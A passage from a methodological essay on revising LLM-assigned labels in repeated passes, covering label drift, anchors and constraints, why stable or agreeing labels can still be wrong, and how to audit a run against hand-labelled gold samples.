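where x is a set of items and Q(x) is the probability of encountering it. In a revision run the items are the same every time, so the average reduces to P(h | x), with the definitions counted as part of x. This is what the model would conclude from reading all the sentences and definitions without any labels. In this ideal case, repeated passes erase the first-pass labels, right or wrong, and their endpoint contains no information beyond the texts, the definitions and the model's prior.

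Perfors and Navarro also tested the idea with people, who learned invented words for 36 squares of different sizes and shades. Each person's answers were taught to the next person, in chains of 20 people. The words came to separate large squares from small ones when the sizes fell into two clear groups, and dark from light when the shades did. There were only two chains for each arrangement, but the results were consistent. In a trace, the clearest division is between sentences with and without equations, so the same process could easily produce labels based on a sentence's form.

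For the result to apply exactly to revision passes, four things would have to hold:

- Only the labels change between passes, while the model, prompt and texts stay the same.
- All the labels in a pass follow from one interpretation, which the model picks in proportion to its probability given the texts and current labels.
- An interpretation affects the next pass only through the labels it produces.
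- Every interpretation remains possible, so no set of labels can trap the run.

A revision pass usually meets the first and third conditions. It fails the second because the model labels each sentence in a separate call, sees only a few neighbours, and may interpret the labels differently each time. It may also fail the fourth, because if the model's answers are deterministic, the labels can't leave a fixed point once they reach it. The theory is therefore a guide to the direction of drift, but a poor guide to its speed or exact endpoint.

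It does suggest that drift will mostly affect borderline sentences, such as a recalculation that the definitions don't cover. If the text and definitions settle a sentence's label, every plausible interpretation gives the same answer, so the neighbours' labels make little difference.

### Defences and their limits

Logical constraints are the best tested protection against a single label taking over. On Alpaca, the rule that A and B can't each be better than the other forces some labels to be "true" and others "false". Wen and colleagues found that removing such rules often left the best results unchanged but made collapse more likely. For a trace, the analyst could require at least one "checking" label after a sentence such as "Wait, let me check my calculations again." That would keep the label from disappearing, but wouldn't determine how many sentences the check covers. Constraints also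 can't exclude a wrong concept whose labels satisfy them, as labels for political leaning can.

A balance penalty lowers the score of a label set when one label takes too large a share. Gadetsky and colleagues needed one in the version of their method that trains the model. In a run that uses only prompts, a program could reject any flip that would bring a label's share below a fixed minimum.

The right shares are hard to know. If the correct label for 120 of 200 sentences is "calculating" and the penalty forces the three labels to be equally common, at least 53 of those sentences must get a wrong label. A sample of 50 gold labels would give only a rough target, since an estimated share of 20% would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Canavan and colleagues suggest that a model's labels from plain prompting could guide the rebalancing, but warn that misleading features could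 distort those labels too.

Using neighbour labels cautiously means ignoring the doubtful ones. Luke McDowell, Kalyan Gupta and David Aha studied this for linked records in *Cautious Collective Classification* (2009). One of their methods starts with only the most confident labels and adds more in each round. Cautious methods usually did better than those that trusted every estimated label, and the degree of caution generally mattered more than the choice of algorithm. However, those classifiers learned from gold-labelled examples, so their confidence has a firmer basis than an LLM's.

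When Shrivastava and colleagues kept only an LLM's most confident labels as examples, this helped only on TruthfulQA, probably because confidence predicted accuracy better there. The most confident quarter of the labels were much more accurate than average on TruthfulQA, but only slightly more accurate on Alpaca and GSM8K. Keeping only the most confident labels could even do harm if the labels are drifting towards a wrong concept. For example, if the labels follow the form of a sentence, the most confident ones will be those on bare equations, including equations that belong to a check.

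Of these defences, only fixed gold anchors supply information from outside the model. The analyst labels some sentences by hand, shows them with their labels in the prompts, and keeps those labels fixed. In the theory, ordinary first-pass labels lose their influence over time, but an anchor counts as evidence in every round. Anchors within the trace also stop an error from spreading past them. With 20 anchors evenly spaced among 200 sentences, and only adjacent sentences as neighbours, no error can spread beyond the nine sentences between two anchors.

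The choice of anchors matters more than their number. "Let me compute each term" is planning whichever way the analyst treats recalculation, so even a hundred anchors like it would not show which way the analyst treats it. For an ideal Bayesian learner with the 60% leaning and 5% slips from the earlier example, a single anchor at sentence 50 would raise the probability of the analyst's convention from 40% to 93%. An anchor may also be more effective than another line of instructions, since examples in the prompt outweighed an explicit statement of the coin's bias in the coin experiments by Gupta and colleagues.

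There is little direct evidence that anchors help. Wen and colleagues started their search on TruthfulQA with gold labels, random labels or entirely wrong labels. Gold and random labels led to about the same average accuracy, and entirely wrong labels lowered it only moderately. But these labels weren't anchors, because the search could change them later, and the model already handled the concept well. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on unlabelled items from the target task together with labelled items from a much easier task. This sometimes helped, but not reliably. That is a reason to take anchors from the trace itself and from borderline cases where the rival interpretations disagree.

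## Why stable and agreeing labels can still be wrong

Without gold labels, an analyst can still check whether a second run gives the same labels, whether another model agrees with them, and whether they are consistent with each other. Labels can do very well on all three checks even when many of them are wrong. In the table, the model labelled sentence 50 of the running example "calculating", but it should be "checking" according to the definitions in the revision prompt.

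| Property | How to measure it | Why the wrong label can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Run the same model and prompt again and count the matching labels. | The model misreads the sentence in the same way each time. |
| Agreement | Compare labels from different models, prompts or people. | A second model also tends to call every equation "calculating". |
| Coherence | Measure how well the labels predict one another. | Sentences 51 to 58 have the same wrong label. |
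| Correctness | Compare the labels with gold labels. | It can't. |

Revision can make labels more stable, more consistent between runs and more consistent with those of neighbouring items. A model is more likely to keep an item's current label if it sees it, and it can copy labels it sees from other runs. Seeing neighbouring items' labels also makes it more likely to choose a label that fits their pattern. Labels become more correct overall only if revision fixes more errors than it introduces, and nothing in the procedure ensures that.

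### Full agreement at 85% accuracy

Suppose two annotators choose between two labels. Each is right on 85% of the items, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 0.85² = 72.25% of the items and both are wrong on 0.15² = 2.25%, so they agree on 74.5%. They then settle every disagreement by tossing a coin. Exactly one of them was right on each disputed item, so a toss gives the right label half the time. Agreement rises to 100%, but accuracy stays at 72.25% + 12.75% = 85%.

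The exchange has also destroyed useful information, because every item now looks equally settled. Before it, agreed labels were right 97% of the time (72.25/74.5), and disagreements showed which items needed another look.

Reliability statistics lose their usual meaning for the same reason. If two annotators are independent, equally accurate and better than chance, their accuracy a on two-way labels follows from their agreement A:

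a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

The formula gives the correct accuracy of 0.85 from an agreement of 0.745, but it gives an accuracy of 1 from the agreement after the coin tosses. If the two labels are equally common, the coin tosses also raise Cohen's kappa from 0.49 to 1. Kappa and Krippendorff's alpha still measure how closely the labels match. But a high value is evidence of accuracy only because annotators who work separately would rarely match so often unless something in the items guided them both. Once they have seen each other's labels, copying explains the match just as well.

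### Many labels from few judgements

Revision also makes the number of labels a poor guide to the amount of evidence. In the idealised run on sentences 50 to 58, the model based nine "checking" labels on only two observations, the introduction at sentence 49 and the verdict at sentence 59. If it misread both, all nine labels would be wrong.

A standard formula from survey statistics gives the size of the problem. If n labels fall into groups of m, and the errors within a group have a correlation of ρ, an estimate of accuracy from those labels is about as precise as one from

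n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent labels. For a trace of 200 sentences in groups of nine, with ρ = 0.5, that is 40. If every group is right or wrong as a whole, it is only 22.

The same caution applies to votes. If five labellers are each right 85% of the time and work independently, the majority is right 97.3% of the time. If four of them copy the fifth, the vote is unanimous but only 85% accurate.

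### What an exchange of answers adds on average

A coin toss is a crude model of how LLMs respond to other labels. In a debate, several agents (copies of an LLM) answer the same question, read each other's answers and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) analyses a more realistic model of this process. In it, each agent keeps a count for every possible answer. It picks an answer at random, with probability proportional to the counts, and then adds one to an answer's count each time it sees another agent give that answer.

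In one example, four agents each see all four answers, including their own. Each agent starts with a count of 3 for the right answer and 1 for the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 75%. On average, three of the four answers are right. Adding these answers to the counts gives averages of 6 and 2, so the probability of a right answer is still 75% on average. A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. Choi, Zhu and Li prove that an agent's belief in the right answer is a martingale whenever that belief equals the average belief of the agents it sees.

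In an individual run, every agent's belief rises to 7/8 if all four answers happen to be right and falls to 5/8 if only two are. The agents' beliefs move together because they have seen the same answers, so the expected agreement between two agents rises from 62.5% to 64.8% in one round, with no gain in expected accuracy. The counts have also doubled, so later answers shift the beliefs less.

The proof also covers an agent that sees only its own previous answer, which resembles repeated self-review. It doesn't cover agents in a line that see only their immediate neighbours, because one agent's belief can then move predictably towards its neighbours' beliefs. But if all the agents in the line start with the same counts, the average over many runs still stays the same.

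In Choi and colleagues' experiments with five debating copies of Qwen2.5-7B, average accuracy on everyday reasoning changed little between the first and fifth rounds (79.0% to 78.7% on HellaSwag, 82.3% to 83.4% on CommonsenseQA), but accuracy on formal logic fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. Debate also lowered the accuracy of a final vote across seven tasks, from 76.9% when the vote used the agents' independent first answers to 73.8% after two rounds and 70.5% after five. These are small, old models. With three copies of GPT-4, accuracy after debate stayed within about 1.5 points of the accuracy of their vote on four tasks.

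The theory applies most directly when several runs or models compare labels for the same item. In a revision pass, a neighbour's label concerns a different item and can add real information, as the homophily calculation showed. When the exchange only mixes opinions that the model already had, the process is still a martingale.

### Two models against a crowd

When models agree with each other and disagree with people, the people are not necessarily wrong. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 score essays that crowd workers had written after reading news stories about people or nature coming to harm. The workers had rated their own feelings from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire with six emotions, such as "compassionate" and "tender". The models rated the same emotions on the same scale from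 the essay alone.

| Compared scores for 1,000 essays | Krippendorff's alpha | Average difference |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Llama again | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| Llama and GPT-4 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Llama and the writers | 0.27 | 1.72 |
| GPT-4 and the writers | 0.19 | 1.81 |

The consistency in the first row is almost no evidence that the labels are correct, because the researchers set the temperature to zero to produce it. The agreement between models in the second row is better evidence, but both models worked from the same prompt and probably learned from much of the same text, so they could misread an item in the same way.

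Hasan and colleagues suspect that many of the writers' scores are wrong, and some surely are. One writer whose "heart just breaks" for war victims reported the lowest possible empathy, while the models gave that essay 6.4 and 6.08. Three co-authors judged the 20 essays with the largest disagreements without knowing where each score came from, and for 18 of them the majority preferred the model's score.

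However, that test favoured the models, because the co-authors chose the score that best matched the empathy *expressed in the essay*, while the questionnaire asked what the writer *felt*. Someone can be deeply moved and still write a flat summary. The two sets of scores may partly measure different things, in which case a low alpha doesn't mean that either set is wrong.

Training a small model to predict the writers' scores gives better evidence. Replacing the training scores that differed from Llama's by more than 3.5 points raised the median correlation with untouched scores on new essays from 0.33 to 0.45, which suggests that many of the extreme outliers were noise. In a larger training set, though, replacing every score with Llama's lowered the correlation from 0.54 to 0.48. So Llama could help to identify bad scores, but its own scores were a worse guide to what people reported than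 the noisy originals, and neither fact was apparent from an alpha of 0.99.

### Labellers who see each other's work

Two studies have looked at what happens when labellers of the same text exchange labels. The first, *Temperature and Persona Shape LLM Agent Consensus With Minimal Accuracy Gains* (Borchers, Tajik and colleagues, 2025), used transcripts of online mathematics tutoring that people had already labelled with eight codes. Two agents labelled each segment separately and then discussed any difference. If they kept disagreeing, a third agent decided. The researchers varied the temperature and gave some agents an assertive or empathetic persona.

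In a study of six open-weight models covering more than 77,000 decisions, temperature affected whether and when agents reached consensus in every model. Giving the agents different personas delayed consensus in four models. Neither change reliably improved accuracy, and in most conditions a single agent was at least as accurate as the consensus. Consensus reliably improved accuracy for only one model on one code, at low temperatures.

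In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) examined the revisions themselves. They used 1,260 public comments on a proposed US rule about which foods shops must stock to accept food-assistance benefits. Four models and one person each wrote a short label for the main argument in 40 of the comments. In the second round, every model saw all four models' first labels, with its own marked, and labelled each comment again. The person saw the models' labels from both rounds, with supporting quotations.

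The researchers grouped labels with similar meanings and sorted the second-round labels by whether the labeller had kept its own meaning, adopted one that another labeller had used in the first round, or produced a new one.

| Labeller | Labels revised, out of 40 | Revisions that adopted another's meaning | Revisions with a new meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 21 (52.5%) | 12 | 9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 17 (42.5%) | 5 | 12 |
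| Mistral Medium | 17 (42.5%) | 11 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9 (22.5%) | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9 (22.5%) | 9 | 0 |

About two thirds of the models' 52 revisions adopted a meaning that another labeller already had. All of GPT-5.4's and Gemini's revisions did this, and their totals were identical, but the two models behaved differently on 12 of the 40 comments. Most of Llama's revisions adopted a meaning that no other labeller had. Seeing each other's work didn't always bring the labellers to agreement. For one comment about "food deserts", the number of distinct meanings rose from two to four afterwards.

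The human annotator revised labels most often. In one case, a quotation picked out by a model showed the annotator that a label had been too narrow, which is a good reason to change it. But Najera and colleagues state that the counts don't measure label quality, and the table doesn't show which revisions were improvements. The comparison is also limited because the annotator had more to look at than the models did. The models ran at a temperature of 1.0, so some of their labels would probably have changed on a second run anyway. Whether a label counts as kept or new also depends on a similarity threshold that the researchers had to choose by inspection.

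Another part of the study compares agreement with accuracy. When the four models labelled all the comments in their own words, they reached full consensus on only 1.4%. With a list of 17 categories from an earlier expert study, they reached full consensus on 29.9%, and cases with three or four competing themes fell from 78.3% to 12.4%.

The shorter list made agreement easier, but the labels were still often wrong. On 150 comments that the researchers had labelled themselves, the models chose the right theme 41–70% of the time. Mistral's 41% varied by only about two points over ten runs, so it was consistently poor. All four models were 91–93% accurate on whether a comment supported or opposed the rule, so an analyst who checked only that easier label would have greatly overestimated the accuracy of the theme labels.

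### Confidence where no answer is right

Some items have no correct label, and a labeller with good judgement would be unsure about them. Canavan and colleagues tested this by mixing solutions to grade-school mathematics problems with political claims about what ought to be done. Llama 3.1 70B gave each item a truth score, which for the prompting methods was the difference between the log-probabilities of a positive and a negative answer. Ideally, the mathematics scores would be strongly positive or negative and the political scores near the middle.

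The researchers mixed the two sets of scores in equal parts and measured how much of the variance came from the mathematics scores. 100% would mean that only the mathematics scores varied, and 50% that both groups contributed equally. Every method that used no labels for the target task, including bootstrapped few-shot prompting, stayed below 60%. If both groups have the same average score, 60% means that the mathematics scores are spread only about 1.2 times as widely as the political ones.

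Some of these methods ranked the mathematics solutions well, with an AUROC above 0.8, so an analyst who tested them only on mathematics might reasonably have trusted their confidence. The mixture is artificial, and Canavan and colleagues note that some methods reacted to the obvious difference between the two kinds of text. The result still matters for revision passes because guidebooks always leave some cases open, and the model may label those cases confidently in every pass.

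### Whether confidence rises over the rounds

An analyst could use a model's confidence to judge a run if the model became more confident only when it became more accurate. Researchers usually test this with the expected calibration error. They sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers. A bin with 90% average confidence and 70% accuracy, for example, has a gap of 0.2.

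*Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) had Llama-2 7B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model answer multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, then criticise and revise their own answers over several rounds. It measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer tokens. Calibration error tended to rise with repeated revision, and by the fifth round both models' high-confidence answers were less accurate than in the first. With simple prompts, Llama's overall accuracy also fell.

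Adjusting the confidence scores to match accuracy worked best after the last round. Adjusting them only at the start helped much less, probably because each revision changed the confidence again. Scores calibrated on the first pass may therefore be misleading by the time the labels stop changing.

A second study found that calibration improved. In *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) repeatedly told Zephyr-7B to avoid stereotypes or toxic language. On multiple-choice questions about social bias, the model reached its best performance in the first round. Its uncertainty kept falling for about ten rounds, while its calibration error fell early and then levelled off. The model probably began with too little confidence, so becoming more confident brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. The later rounds still made it more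 confident in answers that were no longer improving.

Liu and colleagues also measured how far the model's internal activations leaned towards toxic or non-toxic language when it wrote text. The activations settled on the non-toxic side under repeated instructions to be moral, and on the toxic side under repeated instructions to be immoral. Similarly, if a revision prompt contains a misleading definition, the labels could stop changing while still being wrong.

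Evidence on newer models is limited. Harshavardhan (2026), in *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 to elaborate on their answers over five turns, and compared their stated confidence at the start and end. Claude's fell by 3.2 percentage points on average, mostly on open-ended questions. Gemini's hardly changed, and GPT-5.2's rose by 0.7 points, which could easily be chance with only 15 questions per model.

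GPT-5.2's reported calibration error rose much more, from 0.355 to 0.629. Its confidence had barely moved, so nearly all of that change must come from the way the study scored accuracy, and a third of the questions had no single correct answer. The measure is probably also unstable. When Gemini answered the same questions in fresh conversations, its calibration error dropped from 0.327 on the first attempt to 0.005 on the second, even though a model can't learn from a conversation it never sees.

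In all these studies, the model reviewed a single answer without seeing labels from neighbouring items. Confidence under repeated review can evidently rise, fall or stay level, depending on the model and the task. A revision pass adds another reason to expect a rise, because consistent neighbouring labels make an item's label easier to predict, whether or not the labels are right.

### When agreement does track accuracy

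Even so, agreement is often good evidence. In the example with two annotators, labels they agreed on before any discussion were right 97% of the time, far more often than either annotator's labels alone. Agreement is even stronger evidence when there are more than two possible labels, because annotators who make independent errors seldom choose the same wrong label. Self-consistency voting works for the same reason.

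Choi and colleagues prove that the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of votes grows, provided the labellers work separately, don't share the same errors, and are most likely to choose the right label. If they are most likely to choose a particular wrong label instead, more votes make the majority almost certain to be wrong. For example, if the model has a 70% chance of calling sentence 50 "calculating" when it should be "checking", a vote of five picks the wrong label 84% of the time.

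When annotators share errors, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that a label is right. Suppose the two annotators are still 85% accurate, but an unclear definition makes both of them wrong on the same 10% of items, and their remaining errors are independent. They now agree on 90.6% of the items instead of 74.5%, but the labels they agree on are right only 88.7% of the time instead of 97%. Two runs of one model with the same guidebook are likely to share errors in this way, and different models with different prompts are somewhat less likely to.

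An exchange of labels can also raise accuracy if something in it favours correct answers, and several extensions of the debate theory identify possible conditions for this. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that the expected belief in the right answer rises if agents give more weight to confident answers and confidence correlates with correctness. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) shows the same for agents whose own criticism of the answers tends to favour the correct one. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a third result, by Hu and colleagues, which requires an answer in the exchange that clearly fits the correct interpretation.

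Confidence sometimes meets the first of these conditions. In *SGIC* (2025), a model repeatedly revised its answers to questions about retrieved documents. In every round, its average uncertainty was lower after it corrected a wrong answer than after it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. This average difference doesn't mean confidence can identify individual bad flips, but it is more than the martingale model assumes.

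Favouring the majority is a simpler option. When Choi and colleagues had agents keep any answer that matched the previous round's majority, accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 75.2%. That was below the 76.9% from voting on the first answers without any further rounds. Locking each answer as soon as it was correct raised accuracy to 82.9%, but this requires gold labels.

An ordinary exchange can meet one of these conditions with one model and none with another. In *When Debate Helps* (2026), debate did little better than a simple vote with Qwen2.5-3B but kept a clear advantage with Qwen3-4B under the same protocol. An analyst can't tell these cases apart from the agents' final agreement, and has to check the labels from before and after the exchange against gold labels.

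## Auditing a run and deciding whether to keep its labels

An audit compares a run's first-pass and final labels with labels assigned by hand. A few hundred hand-labelled items are often enough, because only items whose labels changed can have made the run better or worse. In a hypothetical run over 10,000 sentences from many reasoning traces, if 1,000 sentences end with a different label from the one they started with, the audit can draw its sample from those 1,000.

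### The audit, step by step

1. Save the complete set of labels after every pass, including the first.
2. Separate the sentences whose first and final labels differ from those whose labels match, and draw a random sample from each group. Here the analyst draws 200 of the 1,000 changed sentences and 200 of the 9,000 unchanged ones.
3. Have people label the 400 sentences in mixed order, with the definitions and the surrounding text but none of the model's labels.
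4. Compare the first-pass and final labels with the gold labels.

In an audit, a flip is a difference between a sentence's first and final labels, so a label that changed and then changed back counts as unchanged.

The annotators should label without seeing the model's output, because it can influence them. In *Prompting in the Dark*, He, Naphade and Huang (2025) had 20 people write prompts for GPT-4o to rate the sentiment of tweets, then rate 50 tweets themselves. Those who had seen the model's explanations agreed with one another more than the rest did, with an average kappa of 0.333 compared with 0.193. The groups were small and two participants had turned the explanations off themselves, so the evidence is only suggestive, but blind labelling requires nothing extra.

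Each sample's accuracy needs to be weighted by its group's share of the run. Suppose revision changed the labels of a tenth of the sentences. Of the 200 sampled sentences with unchanged labels, 170 are labeled correctly. Of the 200 with changed labels, 70 were correct before revision and 90 are correct after. The weighted accuracy is 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 35% = 80% before revision and 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 45% = 81% after. Pooling all 400 sentences would give 60% and 65%, overstating the gain, because changed sentences make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the run.

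### Testing whether the gain is real

Of the 200 audited flips, 90 went from wrong to right, 70 from right to wrong, and 40 from one wrong label to another. McNemar's test, which Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, used to compare models as annotators, counts only the items that exactly one of the two sets of labels gets right:

(90 − 70)² / (90 + 70) = 400/160 = 2.5

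The estimated improvement is one percentage point, with a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +2.2 points. If revision were as likely to spoil a label as to repair one, a result at least this large would occur about 11% of the time (p ≈ 0.11). The usual threshold is 5%, which corresponds to a test statistic of 3.84, so the audit hasn't established a gain.

A larger audit could settle the matter. If the proportions stayed the same, 308 audited flips would be just enough to reach the threshold. An 80% chance of detecting a real effect of this size would require about 630.

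Even p ≈ 0.11 is probably too favourable, because the test treats flips as independent, but one flip in a revision pass can cause the next. If flips come in groups of four and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the correction for grouped errors divides the test statistic by 2.5, which lowers it to 1.0 and raises p to about 0.32. In *LUCID*, allowing for shared errors among steps from the same problem made standard errors 3 to 3.5 times larger. The safest approach is to resample whole traces repeatedly and recalculate the gain each time.

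### What happened to each label

The overall result can hide opposite changes in different classes. Here are the same 200 flips, sorted by gold label.

| Gold label | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating | 68 | 12 | 10 |
| Planning | 6 | 40 | 12 |
| Checking | 16 | 18 | 18 |
| Total | 90 | 70 | 40 |

Revision corrected many calculating labels but made many correct planning labels wrong. For planning alone, McNemar's statistic is 34²/46 = 25, far too large to be due to chance even after allowing for three tests and some grouping. This pattern is expected when labels that usually stand alone take on their neighbours' label.

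The table's rows are about recall, the share of sentences truly in a class that receive its label. The analyst should also calculate precision, the share of sentences given a label that truly belong to it, and use the sampling weights for both. Splitting errors by position in the trace can also help. *LUCID* found that GPT-5-mini was too strict, especially on computation and verification steps, and stricter towards the end of a trace.

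With these results, it would be hard to justify keeping all the revised labels.

The loss of planning labels is clear and the overall gain is not, so the first-pass labels are the better default. As a compromise, the analyst could accept only some kinds of change. This choice must depend on the old and new labels, since the gold label is unknown for most sentences. For example, the analyst could accept changes from "checking" to "calculating" and reject changes from "planning" to "calculating".

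A rule chosen this way needs to be confirmed on a fresh gold sample, because the top score among several options on one sample is partly due to luck. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend dividing the gold labels into three parts: 10–20% for developing prompts, 40–60% for choosing among the finished candidates, and the remaining 20–30% to be used only once, for the final accuracy estimate. Researchers who revise labels in passes should use the first two parts to choose the neighbours, anchors and number of passes.

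*LUCID* automates the decision. After the model regrades the steps, the program compares the share the model grades as sound with the experts' share on a fresh batch of 100 to 500 steps, and restores the old grades if the gap hasn't narrowed. Restoring the old grades by default is a good idea, but the gap is a weak measure of accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel out.

### Three cheap checks

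Some problems are detectable without gold labels. The three checks below follow from how revision passes work, and there seems to be no published test of them.

**Neighbours from another document.** In this test, the model makes one revision pass in which each sentence appears with the labelled neighbours of a sentence from an unrelated trace. Like randomly chosen neighbours, these carry no information about the sentence, but they form a coherent passage. If the model changes about as many labels as usual, and to the same new labels, it is probably copying its surroundings.

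Running the passes in both directions, with stored answers, tests whether the labels depend on the update order. When the two runs disagree on a sentence, at least one is wrong, so if they disagree on 12% of sentences, their average error rate is at least 6%.

One way to audit a run is to give wrong labels to some sentences whose labels are secure, then compare the next pass with one that starts from the original labels. A sound procedure corrects most of these planted errors and leaves neighbouring labels unchanged. If each error, planted or new, causes 0.3 new errors on average, the total is 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.4 errors for every one planted. If the average is one or more, errors can keep multiplying. Some errors should be planted in groups of adjacent sentences, because isolated errors are easier to correct.

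### Why inspection isn't enough

A run can pass all three checks and still consistently apply the wrong definition. Reading through the output may not reveal this either. Participants in *Prompting in the Dark* revised their prompts at least four times. They inspected GPT-4o's labels after each revision but had no gold labels to measure progress against. After four revisions, accuracy had improved for nine people, fallen for ten and stayed the same for one. Average accuracy rose only slightly, from 54.2% to 55.3%.

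He and colleagues measured accuracy against each participant's own ratings, made at the end of the session, so the low scores don't come from disagreement with someone else's standard. With 50 tweets per person, each tweet accounts for two percentage points, so some of the changes in accuracy must be chance. Looking at more output may have helped: accuracy improved for six of the ten people who received 50 tweets per round and three of the ten who received 10. The study is about revising prompts, but an analyst who judges revision passes by reading the labels is in a similar position.

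### Spending the same budget differently

Even if revision produces a real gain over the first pass, one of several other methods might be a better use of the same budget. The idealised run on a 200-sentence trace took 426 calls when it skipped unchanged prompts and 1,400 when it didn't.

**Independent voting.** The larger budget allows seven separate answers per sentence, and the smaller one allows two. Two answers can reveal a disagreement but can't provide a majority to correct an error. Tseng and colleagues, using models that are now old, compared voting with self-review on 1,000 items from finance, law and biomedicine. GPT-4o scored 67.8% with a direct answer, 66.4% after reviewing and refining its answer, and 68.5% with a vote of five. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the figures were 68.7%, 68.4% and 68.9%. These differences are too small to show which method is better, and voting used more calls.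 Discussion among three different models did better than a majority vote of their first answers, but also used more calls.

A single call can label the whole trace jointly, with all the text in view. Suppose the guidebook has 2,000 tokens, the trace has 6,000, each revision prompt adds 200 tokens of sentences and labels, and cached text costs a tenth of the normal price. Ignoring output, the 426 revision calls cost as much as 170,400 full-price tokens, and one joint labelling costs as much as 6,200. For the same money, the analyst could label the entire trace 27 times and take a vote. Separate replies don't influence each other, although the labels within each reply do. Joint labelling is probably the strongest alternative to revision passes for texts that fit in a prompt, but no study cited here compares the two.

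**A statistical sequence model.** If the first pass provides a probability for each label, a program can find the best sequence without any further calls. It chooses the labels that maximise

Σᵢ log [ p(yᵢ | xᵢ) / p(yᵢ) ] + Σᵢ log T(yᵢ | yᵢ₋₁)

Here p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the first-pass probability, p(yᵢ) is the label's overall frequency, and T is the probability that one label follows another. For the first sentence, T is the label's overall frequency. Dividing by p(yᵢ) avoids counting the label's frequency twice. With three labels, T is a table of nine numbers that the analyst can estimate from gold-labelled traces. The Viterbi algorithm, a standard method, finds the exact maximum by working through the text once and keeping the best sequence that ends in each possible label. The result doesn't depend on an update order, and the search can't stop at a labelling that is only locally best. In the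 five-item example, it would find the labelling that scores 10.

The sequence model's weakness is that it combines scores without rereading the text. Suppose the first pass gives each of sentences 50 to 58 a 90% probability of "calculating" and 10% of "checking", and the overall frequencies of these labels are 60% and 20%. Relative to those frequencies, each sentence favours "calculating" by 3 to 1, and the nine together favour it by nearly 20,000 to 1. If the first pass mislabelled all nine because it lacked the same piece of context, the model would still count them as nine independent pieces of evidence. A sequence model is therefore good for correcting isolated errors, while an LLM that reads "step by step again" in sentence 49 could correct the whole stretch.

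Flips help identify doubtful items even when the new labels are no better than the old ones. In the invented run, the first-pass label was wrong for 65% of the flipped sentences and 15% of the others, so people correct over four times as many errors per hour by labelling flipped sentences than by labelling the others. The audit of the 200 flips alone corrects 130 first-pass errors, while the whole run added an estimated 100 correct labels. Human labels cost far more than a model's, but an audit needs them anyway.

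### Revising the instructions instead

When many flips involve the same borderline case, it may be better to change the guidebook and repeat the first pass. The analyst can read a new rule and reject it, which is much harder to do with a gradual shift in thousands of labels. Each item is also still labeled independently.

Kim and Yoon (2026) automated this in *DiZiNER* for named entity recognition, the task of marking names and terms in a text and assigning each a type. Eight open-weight models from different developers label the same 25 texts separately. A program finds the words on which they disagree most, and GPT-5 mini rewrites the instructions to address the causes. The type definitions stay fixed, and the cycle repeats up to five times.

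On 14 of 18 benchmarks, the method beat the best earlier results for systems without task-specific training. On two datasets used to compare it with voting, it averaged an F1 score of 69.6. A majority vote of the models' initial answers scored 66.6, and the best of four ways of combining them scored 67.0. The refinement cost more because it required extra rounds, but each round covered only 25 texts and cost $2.67, regardless of how many items were labeled afterwards.

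Performance peaked after 2.7 rounds on average, then declined on some datasets because of overcorrection. Kim and Yoon also warn that the instructions may drift from a dataset's conventions. Replacing the disagreements with gold labels raised the score by only 0.3 points on average, but by 10.5 on one dataset and 5.6 on another. Gold labels seem to help most where the right answer depends on a convention the models wouldn't apply by default, such as counting recalculation as "checking".

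A second study, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026), started from guidelines that people had already written. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek marked diseases, chemicals and other terms in biomedical abstracts. Adding those guidelines to a short prompt raised GPT-5's F1 score from 0.46 to 0.73 on a set of disease names, and from 0.80 to 0.85 on a set of chemicals and diseases.

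The models then refined the guidelines using 10 gold-labelled abstracts. In each round, the model explained its most common type of error, wrote a general rule with an exception, and added it to the guidelines. If a round brought no improvement, the program discarded the latest rule and stopped. On 100 other abstracts, refinement typically added 0.01–0.03 to the F1 score. The gains were statistically significant on every dataset for Gemini but on none for DeepSeek. In one run, the first new rule reduced a common type of missed disease from seven cases to one, but refinement also produced new false positives.

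*LUCID* gives a model feedback on how its grades differ from the experts', for example that it calls 83.1% of steps correct when the true rate is 91.3%. One round of feedback cut GPT-5-mini's gap from 7.8 to 0.9 percentage points. The feedback made the model less strict but no better at telling sound steps from unsound ones, so it only helps a labeller that is already capable but biased. Telling the model only the overall gap worked as well as giving it a detailed profile of its errors.

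Together, these studies support writing thorough guidelines first, adding a few rules for recurring errors, and then testing whether revision passes improve the resulting labels.

### How label errors distort conclusions

People usually label data to answer some other question, and a small number of errors can make the answer wrong. Suppose 20% of the sentences in each of two reasoning models' traces are "checking". Model A checks its work in long stretches and model B in single sentences. Revision passes keep the "checking" label on the long stretches but remove it from many of the single sentences, so the final labels capture 95% of A's checking and 60% of B's, with no false positives. A now appears to check in 19% of sentences and B in 12%. Overall accuracy is 95.5%, but the analyst would report a large difference that doesn't exist, and a bigger dataset would make it look more certain.

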